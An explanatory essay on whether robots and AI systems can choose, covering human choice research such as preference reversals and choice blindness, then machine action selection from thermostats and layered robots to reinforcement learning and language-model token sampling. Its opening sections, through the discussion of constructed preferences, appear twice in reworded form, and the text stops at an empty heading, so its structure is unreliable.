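# Whether robots and AI systems can choose: preferences, decision-making and choice in machines

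## What people do when they choose

Robots and AI systems select actions. A vacuum robot turns left at a table leg, a chess program moves a bishop, and a language model (a system trained to continue text, usually trained further to act as an assistant) produces text word by word and, on longer tasks, selects which file to open next. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this is choosing in the sense that a person chooses a flat or a meal. Some think that machines decide things without ever choosing. Others would say that any system chooses if its behaviour is best understood in terms of preferences and options. Still others would attribute choice only to systems with the right inner states or, in the case of language models, to the characters the models play.

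Action selection is any process that determines which action a machine performs next. Choosing, in the ordinary sense, is settling on one of several recognised options because of what one prefers, with control over the result. Every machine that acts selects actions, but it is an open question whether this ever amounts to choosing, and whether the machine's work requires it to. The discussion starts with people because they are the only case of choosing that nearly everyone accepts.

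### The parts of a choice

Suppose a woman has looked at three flats and must tell the letting agent by evening which one she wants. She knows that she can have any of the three and that taking one means losing the others. She likes some of them better than others. She weighs the light in one, the noise in another and the kitchen in the third. Eventually she stops deliberating, settles on a flat, rings the agent and signs. Until she signs she can change her mind, and if she had preferred a different flat she would have rung about that one.

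The philosopher Richard Holton argues in *The Act of Choice* (2006) that settling on a flat takes more than weighing the options. On his account, choice is itself an action, and a person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine it. This leaves open whether something else does. In a review of Holton's later book, Ferrero (2012) describes his view that choosing takes time, concentration and some effort. A second review, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that people often choose without having judged any option to be the best, so choosing cannot simply be acting on such a judgement. They may be indifferent, think the options beyond comparison or, most often, lack the time to work out which is best. For example, the woman may ring at six because that is the deadline.

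Control separates an action from something that merely happens to a body. In a text on free will, the John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes a woman called Jan who shoves into other people, in two cases that might look the same to an onlooker. If a seizure threw her against them, blaming her would be strange, since she neither wanted nor intended the movement and could not control it. If she did it while rushing to reach a Broadway play before the doors closed, she could be blamed.

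### What people mean by choice

That analysis was made without surveying ordinary speakers, who might mean something else. Many scholars have assumed that they do, and that the everyday idea of a free choice involves a soul or a decision that nothing caused. Monroe and Malle (2009), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked American students to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave a usable answer, 65% mentioned the ability to make a decision or a choice, 33% mentioned doing what one wants, and 29% mentioned freedom from internal or external constraints. (Some mentioned more than one.) Only one answer came close to describing an uncaused cause. The researchers then told the students that, according to neuroscientists, neural impulses cause all behaviour and the feeling of control is an illusion. About half rejected this outright and a quarter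 accepted it. Among the 94 who offered a counterargument, the most common reply was that people do choose, and these students often granted that neural impulses influence the choice.

Monroe, Malle and Kyle Dillon then tested which features of an agent lead people to blame it. Brown University (2014) reported that 197 online volunteers read about rule-breaking by one of five characters: a normal human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. The volunteers mostly thought that the human without self-control had a soul but no free will, and that the cyborg had free will but no soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without self-control least. The best predictors of free will and blame were the ability to choose intentionally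 and freedom from other agents' control. In a second experiment with 124 people, having a soul accounted for 7% of the prediction of free will and none of the prediction of blame.

If the everyday concept of choice requires neither a soul nor a break in the chain of causes, it does not exclude machines merely for being machines. But the character who passed without a soul had a human brain, so the experiment cannot show whether people would say the same of a system with no human parts that appeared to choose well. Children seem less sure that robots differ from people. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard showed 32 children aged five to seven videos of either a boy or a small humanoid robot that always played a science game. The children were about as likely to answer that the robot "chose to" play as that the boy did. When playing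 the usual game would hurt someone's feelings, the children predicted that the boy would switch games but split about evenly on whether the robot would.

Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants and found much the same everyday concept: the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, uncoerced and reasonably free of constraint. They found the evidence on determinism and consciousness inconclusive. Most of the samples came from the United States, and many participants were students or graduates. Consciousness may matter more than the early studies suggest. In five experiments with 1,596 people, Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, found that people attributed less free will to an agent without a soul, but only because they thought it less able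 to make conscious decisions. Anyone arguing that a machine has free will would therefore still have to address whether it can decide consciously.

### Preference, utility and cycles

People choose because of what they prefer, and "prefer" has a more exact meaning than it seems to. To prefer A to B is to be disposed to favour A over B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference is somebody's, and that it ranks one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" can apply to one thing alone. Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. If the woman prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 will represent her preferences, and so will 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. (For gambles the sizes count too. The expected utility of a gamble is the utility of each outcome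 times its probability, added up.)

Numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are transitive, meaning that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle. No numbers can represent these preferences, because the utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

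Ordinary choices can form a cycle. The Encyclopedia gives an example with boxes of Christmas ornaments, which also works for flats. Suppose flat A is noticeably brighter than B, B is noticeably quieter than C, and C has a noticeably better kitchen than A. On each feature, the third flat falls in between and is hard to tell from either of the others. She can therefore see only one difference between any two flats, and that difference decides her choice. She prefers A to B for its light, B to C for its quiet, and C to A for its kitchen.

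The standard argument against preferences that run in a circle is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying whatever has happened before, but a collector who noticed the pattern could stop trading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the assumption is open to dispute.

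Gaps in a ranking are different from cycles and less serious. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. A set of preferences is coherent to the extent that it is free of cycles and responds to relevant changes in the options.

Another problem is how to find out what somebody prefers. A stated preference is what a person says she would pick when her answer has no consequences, while a revealed preference is what she picks when she must live with the result. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone and leave mental states out of it. By that definition, a machine would only need to pick in a regular way to have preferences. Most economists have not followed him and now take a preference to be something in the mind, but the same disagreement has come up again over machines.

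### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people had coherent preferences in their heads, it should not matter how anyone asked about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that it matters a great deal. Take one of their pairs of bets. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

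- safe bet: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 dollars
- long shot: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 dollars

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Anybody with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the bet they had picked. Yet 127 of the 173 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

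Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. In their model, each student has one true ranking of the bets but misreports it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. No values of the model's parameters reproduced the results. Its best fit made reversals equally common in both directions, whereas 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% went the other way. The students were not indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they went on to reverse it and at 3.06 when they did not.

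Those were stated preferences about imaginary bets. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and with reminders of their earlier answers. Six reversed whenever they had picked the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released the record of one student's interview. Three times he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. When he priced each bet three times, he put the safe bet at 400 every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A dealer trading on these answers could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and end up 150 points ahead with both bets again.

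The experimenters interviewed eleven students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after the experimenters explained this sort of money pump to them. The other two still refused, insisting that both answers were what they truly felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

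Their explanation is that people use different mental procedures to choose and to set prices. A person who sets a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features, usually by too little, which inflates the price of long shots. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but supports this explanation. Changing the amounts to lose affected only people's choices, while changing the amounts to win affected only their prices.

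### Defending a choice one did not make

Reversals do not show whether people know what they have just chosen and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid a card across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had rejected.

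Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They were no better at detecting swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. People with unlimited time did better than those with two or five seconds, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps.

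On the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had actually chosen, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed something odd and were merely reluctant to mention it.

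The result shows that a fluent and sincere account of why someone chose something is not good evidence that those reasons produced the choice. But it is easy to overstate, because the faces were strangers, nothing depended on the answer, and few people expect a psychologist to use sleight of hand. The woman who signed for flat A would notice if the agent gave her the keys to flat B.

### Preferences made on the spot

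Many psychologists conclude that people construct a preference when a question calls for one, using whatever information the question makes easy to use, rather than looking it up in a finished list. One student in the roulette experiment expressed something close to this view when he explained that the long shot's value to him had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

A more conservative reading is that perhaps the choices express what people really prefer and the prices are miscalculated. This fits the six students who gave way after a little persuasion, since they behaved like people correcting a mistake, but not the two who stood by both answers. The experiments do not settle which reading is right. On either reading, a single way of asking is a poor guide to the whole of what someone prefers.

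## What people do when they choose

Robots and AI systems constantly select actions. A vacuum robot turns left at a table leg, and a chess program moves a bishop. A language model (a system trained to continue text, usually trained further to act as an assistant) produces one word after another and, on longer tasks, selects which file to open next. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this is choosing in the way a person chooses a flat or a meal. Some think that machines decide but never choose. Others think a system chooses if its behaviour is best understood in terms of preferences and options, while others also require the right inner states. For language models, some attribute choice to the characters the models play.

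Action selection is any process that determines which action a machine performs next. Choosing, in the ordinary sense, is settling on one of several recognised options because of what one prefers, with control over the result. Every machine that acts selects actions, but it is an open question whether machines ever choose in doing so, and whether their work requires them to. This report considers people first because they are the only case of choosing that nearly everybody accepts.

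### The parts of a choice

Suppose a woman has looked at three flats and must tell the letting agent by evening which one she wants. She knows that she can have any of the three and that taking one means losing the others. She likes some better than others. She considers the light in one, the noise in another and the kitchen in the third until she settles on a flat. Then she rings the agent and signs. She can change her mind until she signs, and if she had preferred a different flat, she would have rung about that one.

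After the woman has weighed the flats, she still has to settle on one, a step that is easy to overlook. The philosopher Richard Holton argues in *The Act of Choice* (2006) that choice is itself an action, and that a person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine it. His claim leaves open whether something else does. Ferrero (2012), in a review of Holton's later book, describes his view as being that choosing takes time, concentration and some effort. A second review, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that settling cannot just be acting on a judgement about which option is best, because people often choose without having made one. They may be indifferent, or think the options cannot be compared, or, most often, lack the time to work out which is best. The woman, for example, may ring at six because that is the deadline, whether or not she has worked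 out which flat is best.

Control separates an action from something that merely happens to a body. The John Templeton Foundation (2020), in a text on free will, describes a woman called Jan who shoves into other people. If a seizure threw her against them, blaming her would be strange, since she neither wanted nor intended the movement and could not control it. The shove might look the same from a distance if she did it while rushing to reach a Broadway play before the doors closed, but then she would be open to blame.

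### What people mean by choice

That analysis doesn't draw on studies of ordinary speakers, who might mean something else. Many scholars have assumed that the everyday idea of a free choice involves a soul or an uncaused decision. Monroe and Malle (2009), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked American students to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave a usable answer, 65% mentioned the ability to make a decision or a choice, 33% mentioned doing what one wants, and 29% mentioned freedom from internal or external constraints. (Some mentioned more than one.) Only one answer came close to describing an uncaused cause. The researchers then told the students that, according to neuroscientists, neural impulses cause all behaviour and the feeling of control is an illusion. About half rejected this outright and a quarter accepted it. Among the 94 who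 offered a counterargument, the most common reply was that people do choose, and students who gave it often granted that neural impulses influence the choice.

Monroe, Malle and Kyle Dillon then tested which features of an agent lead people to blame it. Brown University (2014) reported that 197 online volunteers read about rule-breaking by one of five characters: a normal human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. The volunteers mostly credited the human without self-control with a soul but not free will, and the cyborg with free will but not a soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without self-control least. The best predictors of free will and blame were the ability to choose intentionally and freedom from other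 agents' control. In a second experiment with 124 people, having a soul accounted for 7% of the prediction of free will and none of that of blame. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) later suggested that shaking people's general belief in free will hardly alters their moral judgements because those judgements depend on whether the particular agent could choose.

If the everyday concept of choice requires neither a soul nor a break in the chain of causes, then being a machine does not by itself rule out choosing. But the character judged able to choose without a soul had a human brain, so the experiment cannot show whether people would say the same of a system with no human parts that appeared to choose well. Children seem less sure that robots differ from people. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, showed 32 children aged five to seven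 videos of either a boy or a small humanoid robot that always played a science game. The children were about as likely to say that the robot "chose to" play as that the boy did. But when playing the usual game would hurt someone's feelings, they predicted that the boy would switch games and split about evenly on whether the robot would.

Lam and Yeung (*Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, 2025) reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants and found much the same everyday concept of free will, as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, uncoerced and reasonably free of constraint. They found the evidence on determinism and consciousness inconclusive, and most of the samples came from the United States and included many students and graduates. Consciousness may matter more than the early studies suggest. In five experiments with 1,596 people, Vonasch, Baumeister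 and Mele (*Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, 2019) found that people judged an agent without a soul to have less free will, but only because they thought it less able to make conscious decisions. Anyone who credits a machine with choice would still have to address whether it can decide consciously.

### Preference, utility and cycles

People choose because of what they prefer, and "prefer" has a more exact meaning than it seems to. To prefer A to B is to be disposed to favour A over B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference is somebody's, and that it ranks one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" can apply to one thing alone. Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. If the woman prefers flat A to flat B and flat B to flat C, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 will represent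 her preferences, and so will 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. (For gambles the sizes count too. The expected utility of a gamble is the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up.)

Numbers can represent preferences only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that the woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a preference cycle. Her utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) cannot be larger than itself.

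Preferences can form a cycle even in ordinary choices. The Encyclopedia's example uses boxes of Christmas ornaments, but it also works for flats. Suppose flat A is noticeably brighter than B, B is noticeably quieter than C, and C has a noticeably better kitchen than A. On each of these features, the third flat falls in between and is hard to tell from either of the others. Someone comparing any two of the flats then sees only one difference and decides by it, preferring A to B for the light, B to C for the quiet and C to A for the kitchen.

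The standard argument against preferences that run in a circle is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, so she ends up with the stamp she started with and has paid thirty cents. The argument depends on her continuing to pay whatever has happened before, but a collector who noticed the pattern could stop trading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption is open to dispute.

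Gaps in a ranking are different from cycles and less serious. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. A set of preferences is coherent to the extent that it is free of cycles and responds to relevant changes in the options.

Researchers can find out what a person prefers by asking what she would pick when the answer has no consequences (her stated preference) or by observing what she picks when she must live with the result (her revealed preference). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. By that definition a machine could easily have preferences, since it would only need to choose consistently. Most economists now, however, take a preference to be something in the mind, and the same disagreement has arisen over machines.

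### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people had coherent preferences in their heads, it should not matter how anyone asked about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that it matters a great deal. Take one of their pairs of bets. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

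- safe bet: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 dollars
- long shot: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 dollars

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the bet they had picked. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

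Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these reversals. Their model assumed that each student has one true ranking and misreports it at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No parameter values reproduced the results. The model's closest fit would make reversals equally common in both directions, but 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% went the other way. The students were not indifferent between the bets, either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they stuck to it.

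Those were stated preferences about imaginary bets. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and with reminders of their earlier answers. Six priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A dealer could use these answers to sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet he preferred, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. The dealer would have both bets again and be 150 points ahead.

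The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to eleven of the students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed one only after hearing how a money pump would work. Two refused to change, insisting that their answers reflected how they truly felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

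Their explanation is that people use different mental procedures to choose between bets and to price them. A person who sets a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features, usually by too little, which inflates the price of long shots. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this explanation. It produced fewer reversals, but differences in the amount to lose correlated only with people's choices, and differences in the amount to win only with their prices.

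### Defending a choice one did not make

People whose preferences reverse may still know what they have just chosen and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid a card across the table for the participant to pick up and, on some trials, asked for the reasons for the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had turned down.

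Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. They noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. People with unlimited time noticed more than those given two or five seconds, but even with dissimilar faces they immediately noticed no more than 27%.

On the remaining trials people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others fit the face the participant had really chosen, as when one praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants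 had noticed something odd and were merely reluctant to mention it.

This result shows that a fluent and sincere account of why someone chose something does not establish that those reasons produced the choice. It is easy to overstate, however, because the faces were strangers, nothing depended on the answer, and few people expect a psychologist to use sleight of hand. The woman who signed for flat A would notice if the agent gave her the keys to flat B.

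### Preferences made on the spot

Findings like these have led psychologists to think that people construct a preference when a question calls for one, using whatever information the question makes easy to use, rather than consulting a finished list. One student in the roulette experiment came close to this view when he explained that the value he put on the long shot had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

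A more conservative reading is that people's choices show what they really prefer, and that they miscalculate when they set prices. This would explain the six students who gave way after a little persuasion, as if correcting a mistake, but not the two who stood by their answers. The experiments don't show which reading is right, but on either one, asking in only one way is a poor guide to all of someone's preferences.

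People are still fairly consistent when the question is asked the same way. The student with the 400-point bet chose it three times out of three and gave it the same price each time, and 70% of the students in the first experiment never priced a safe bet above its long shot. In the face experiment, people with two seconds and people with unlimited time spread their choices over the pairs in the same way. The two bets in each pair were also closely matched by design, so we can infer little from the reversals about choices between very different options. Lichtenstein and Slovic saw no need to call the behaviour irrational. Shortcuts save effort, and they may work well enough outside the laboratory, where nobody has arranged the choices to exploit them.

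People meet the ordinary standard of choice only in part, and it would be unfair to hold a machine to a stricter one. The same questions still apply to it. Are its preferences consistent, or do they change with the wording? Do they guide what it does, or does it only produce good reasons, as people did when handed the wrong photograph? Is there one chooser? A student pressed about his bets answered that choosing and pricing had given him "two different perspectives on the problem", but he was still one person, and the points he stood to lose were his own. It is not obvious in advance that the same is true of a robot or a language model.

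## How robots and AI systems select what to do

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that selects actions. Suppose it switches the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off when the room rises above 21°C. A rule ties each action to a temperature reading, and nothing inside the device ranks one action above the other. The engineer wrote the rule, and whoever set the dial supplied the preference for a room at about 20°C.

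Many robots still run partly on if-then rules. A cheap robot vacuum might have one rule for bumping into things (back up and turn) and another for a battery below 15% (head for the dock). Both rules apply at once if the robot hits a chair leg on its way to the dock, so the programmer has to give one priority over the other before the robot leaves the factory. That priority is the only ranking in the machine.

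### Layers that override one another

Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed three systems: a sensing system to turn raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, a planning system, and an execution system. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) describes a controller with no central planner. It consists of layers, each made up of simple modules that run at their own pace and exchange small messages. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower one keeps running.

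Suppose such a robot is crossing an office. One layer makes it wander by producing a random heading every so often. A higher layer, which handles exploration, replaces that heading with one towards the far door. If somebody steps in front of the robot, the obstacle-avoidance layer, which has been running all along, turns it aside. Then the robot heads for the door again. It never lists "go to the door" and "avoid the person" as options to compare.

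Brooks listed eight levels of competence for a robot to acquire one at a time. They start with avoiding contact and wandering about, go on to exploring and building a map, and end with reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly. The 1985 memo demonstrated the system only in a detailed simulation. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) reports that the system had since controlled a real robot that wandered around a laboratory, which is one of the lowest levels on the list.

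A layered robot's priorities are recorded only in its wiring, where Brooks set which layers could suppress others. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that such a machine has no distinction between central and peripheral systems, and that only an observer attributes central control to what is really "a collection of competing behaviors". This claim bears on whether a machine contains a single chooser.

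Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that a creature can go only so far without concepts. Choosing a flat seems to require them. A woman comparing three flats can be in at most one of them at a time, so she has to keep the others in mind, which a control layer that only reacts to its sensors cannot do.

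### Scoring plans against a cost function

A planner predicts where each course of action would lead and gives the result a number. Engineers usually work with costs, so the lowest number wins. (A cost is a utility with the sign reversed.)

Suppose a cleaning robot has a low battery and two dirty rooms to clean. It can clean one of them before returning to the charger, or return now. Its cost function adds 10 points for each room left dirty, plus 20 points times the chance that the battery will run out before the robot reaches the charger. The program uses the battery level and the distance to estimate that chance at 30% if the robot cleans another room and 5% if it returns now.

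- clean one more room: 10 × 1 + 20 × 0.30 = 16
- return to the charger: 10 × 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 21

So the robot cleans. Suppose customers keep complaining about robots stranded under the sofa, and an engineer raises the weight on running out of battery from 20 to 60.

- clean one more room: 10 × 1 + 60 × 0.30 = 28
- return to the charger: 10 × 2 + 60 × 0.05 = 23

The robot now returns to the charger, although the rooms, the battery and the predictions haven't changed. Its choice switches at a weight of 40, where both options score 22. The weights and the predictions together determine the ranking. The engineer set the weights, though the owner may have some influence over them through a "deep clean" button in the app.

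The choice also depends on how far ahead the program searches. In the sums above, a room still dirty at the end of this trip counts as dirty for good. A planner that considered longer plans would include going out again after charging. Both rooms would then end up clean under either plan, so the plans would differ only in battery risk. Returning first would be the better choice even at the original weight, with a penalty of 1 against 6 for the other plan.

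A planner with fixed weights and predictions gives every plan a single number, so it cannot have a preference cycle like the one with the three flats. In this respect it is more consistent than the students who priced bets for Lichtenstein and Slovic. But this consistency doesn't show that the weights are good, because any fixed weights would produce it, including ones that leave the robot stranded every evening.

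### Programs with "beliefs" and "desires"

Belief-desire-intention programs have parts named after mental states, a vocabulary taken from the philosophy of action, in particular Michael Bratman's work on plans. In a cleaning robot, the beliefs would be a table of facts (the battery is at 18%, the study is dirty), the desires a list of goals (a clean study, a charged battery), and the intentions the plans that the robot has started on. The programmer also writes a library of plans, each with its goal and the conditions under which it applies. One plan for cleaning a room might have the robot drive there and vacuum, provided the battery is above 30%.

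The program then runs in a loop. It updates the beliefs from the sensors, finds the goals that are still unmet, looks up plans whose conditions hold, adds one of them to the intentions and carries out its next step. At 18% battery the cleaning plan's condition doesn't hold, so the program adds the charging plan instead. If several plans qualify, the program may use priority numbers or take the plan that comes first in the file, and the programmer sets the ranking in both cases.

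"Desire" here names a data structure. If a programmer renamed it "list 2" throughout the code, the robot would behave the same way. The label is therefore no evidence that the robot has desires, though this does not prove that it has none.

Intentions make the program finish cleaning the study before it takes up a new goal, unless something cancels the plan. Without them, it would have to reconsider everything on every pass through the loop, and might shuttle between two equally dirty rooms without cleaning either. Of these older designs, the one with intentions comes closest to settling on an option in Holton's sense. But the programmer also decides how readily the robot reconsiders, whereas the woman looking at flats decides for herself when she has thought enough.

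### Learning which action pays

In all the designs described so far, a person wrote either the ranking or the weights that produce it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions that have brought reward, so the programmer specifies the reward and the system learns the ranking from experience.

Suppose the cleaning robot can start its round in the hall or in the kitchen. The programmer awards points for dirt collected, and on a typical day the hall yields 4 and the kitchen 10. The program doesn't have these figures. It keeps an action value for each option, which is a running estimate of the reward that option brings, and both values start at 0. After each round it moves the value of the action it took halfway towards the reward it received:

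new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

Say the robot starts in the hall. The hall's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2, while the kitchen's stays at 0. If the program always took the action with the highest value, it would start in the hall for ever and never try the kitchen. Programmers therefore make such systems try a random action now and then, perhaps one time in ten. The first time the robot starts in the kitchen, the kitchen's value rises to 5, which is more than the hall's can ever reach. From then on, the robot starts in the kitchen except on the occasional random round, and the kitchen's value rises to 7.5, then 8.75, and on towards 10.

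A cleaning robot can learn to prefer the kitchen to the hall without being told to, and its programmer may not know that the kitchen is dirtier. But the programmer did decide that collecting dirt earns points and that, for example, giving the owner a quiet morning does not. If the hall became dirtier, the robot's learned values would eventually favour the hall, but only after it had tried both rooms often enough, whereas a planner's ranking changes as soon as somebody edits a weight. People who think choosing requires the right inner states disagree about whether a learned value like this is a desire.

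### Picking the next word

A language model selects tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose somebody describes two flats, asks which to take, and the model is about to produce either "A" or "B". (Every other token scores too low to matter.) "A" has a score of 2.0 and "B" a score of 1.0. The softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

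- "A": e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%
- "B": e^1.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 2.72 / 10.11, or about 27%

A setting called the temperature divides the scores before this step. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4.0 and 2.0, which gives "A" a probability of about 88%. At a temperature of 2, they become 1.0 and 0.5, and the probability of "A" drops to about 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token is chosen almost every time. The temperature affects how often the other token is chosen, but never which token is more likely.

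At a temperature of 1, the model recommends flat B in about 27 runs out of 100, although nothing about the flats has changed. One could call this a noisy preference for flat A or say that a random number determined the recommendation, and the mechanism fits both descriptions.

It is harder to say who set this ranking than who set the cleaning robot's. The scores depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which training first adjusted so that the model could predict text written by people. For an assistant, the developer then adjusted them further to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks had scored highly. A score of 2.0 for "A" therefore reflects the habits of many writers, the developer's ideas of a good answer, and what the user said about the flats. Nobody chose that score directly, although the developer or the user does choose the temperature.

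### Reasoning first and calling tools

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They still pick each word by the same procedure, but the scores for the answer now depend on the reasoning as well as the question. Suppose the model writes that the user works nights and that flat A faces a school playground. The score for "A" might fall from 2.0 to 0.5 while "B" stays at 1.0, and the probability of "A" would drop from 73% to about 38%. The model can thus compare the options on one feature after another before answering. Developers encourage useful reasoning by rewarding passages that end in correct answers. However, the written reasons may not be the ones that changed the scores, just as the people Johansson and Hall handed the wrong photograph gave reasons that had not determined their choice.

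Tool use lets a model's output have effects outside the conversation. The developer gives the model a list of functions it may call, such as a web search, with a description of each. When the model writes a call in the right format, an ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes a robot that has to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish. The right bin depends on where the robot is, so the model first looks up the local recycling rules. The local authority has set the rules for choosing a bin, and the model only has to find and apply them.

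The developer decides which tools a model can use, and those tools determine its options. A model that can call a search engine and operate a gripper has different actions to select from than one that can only produce text or speech.

### Robots that join a language model to a motor controller

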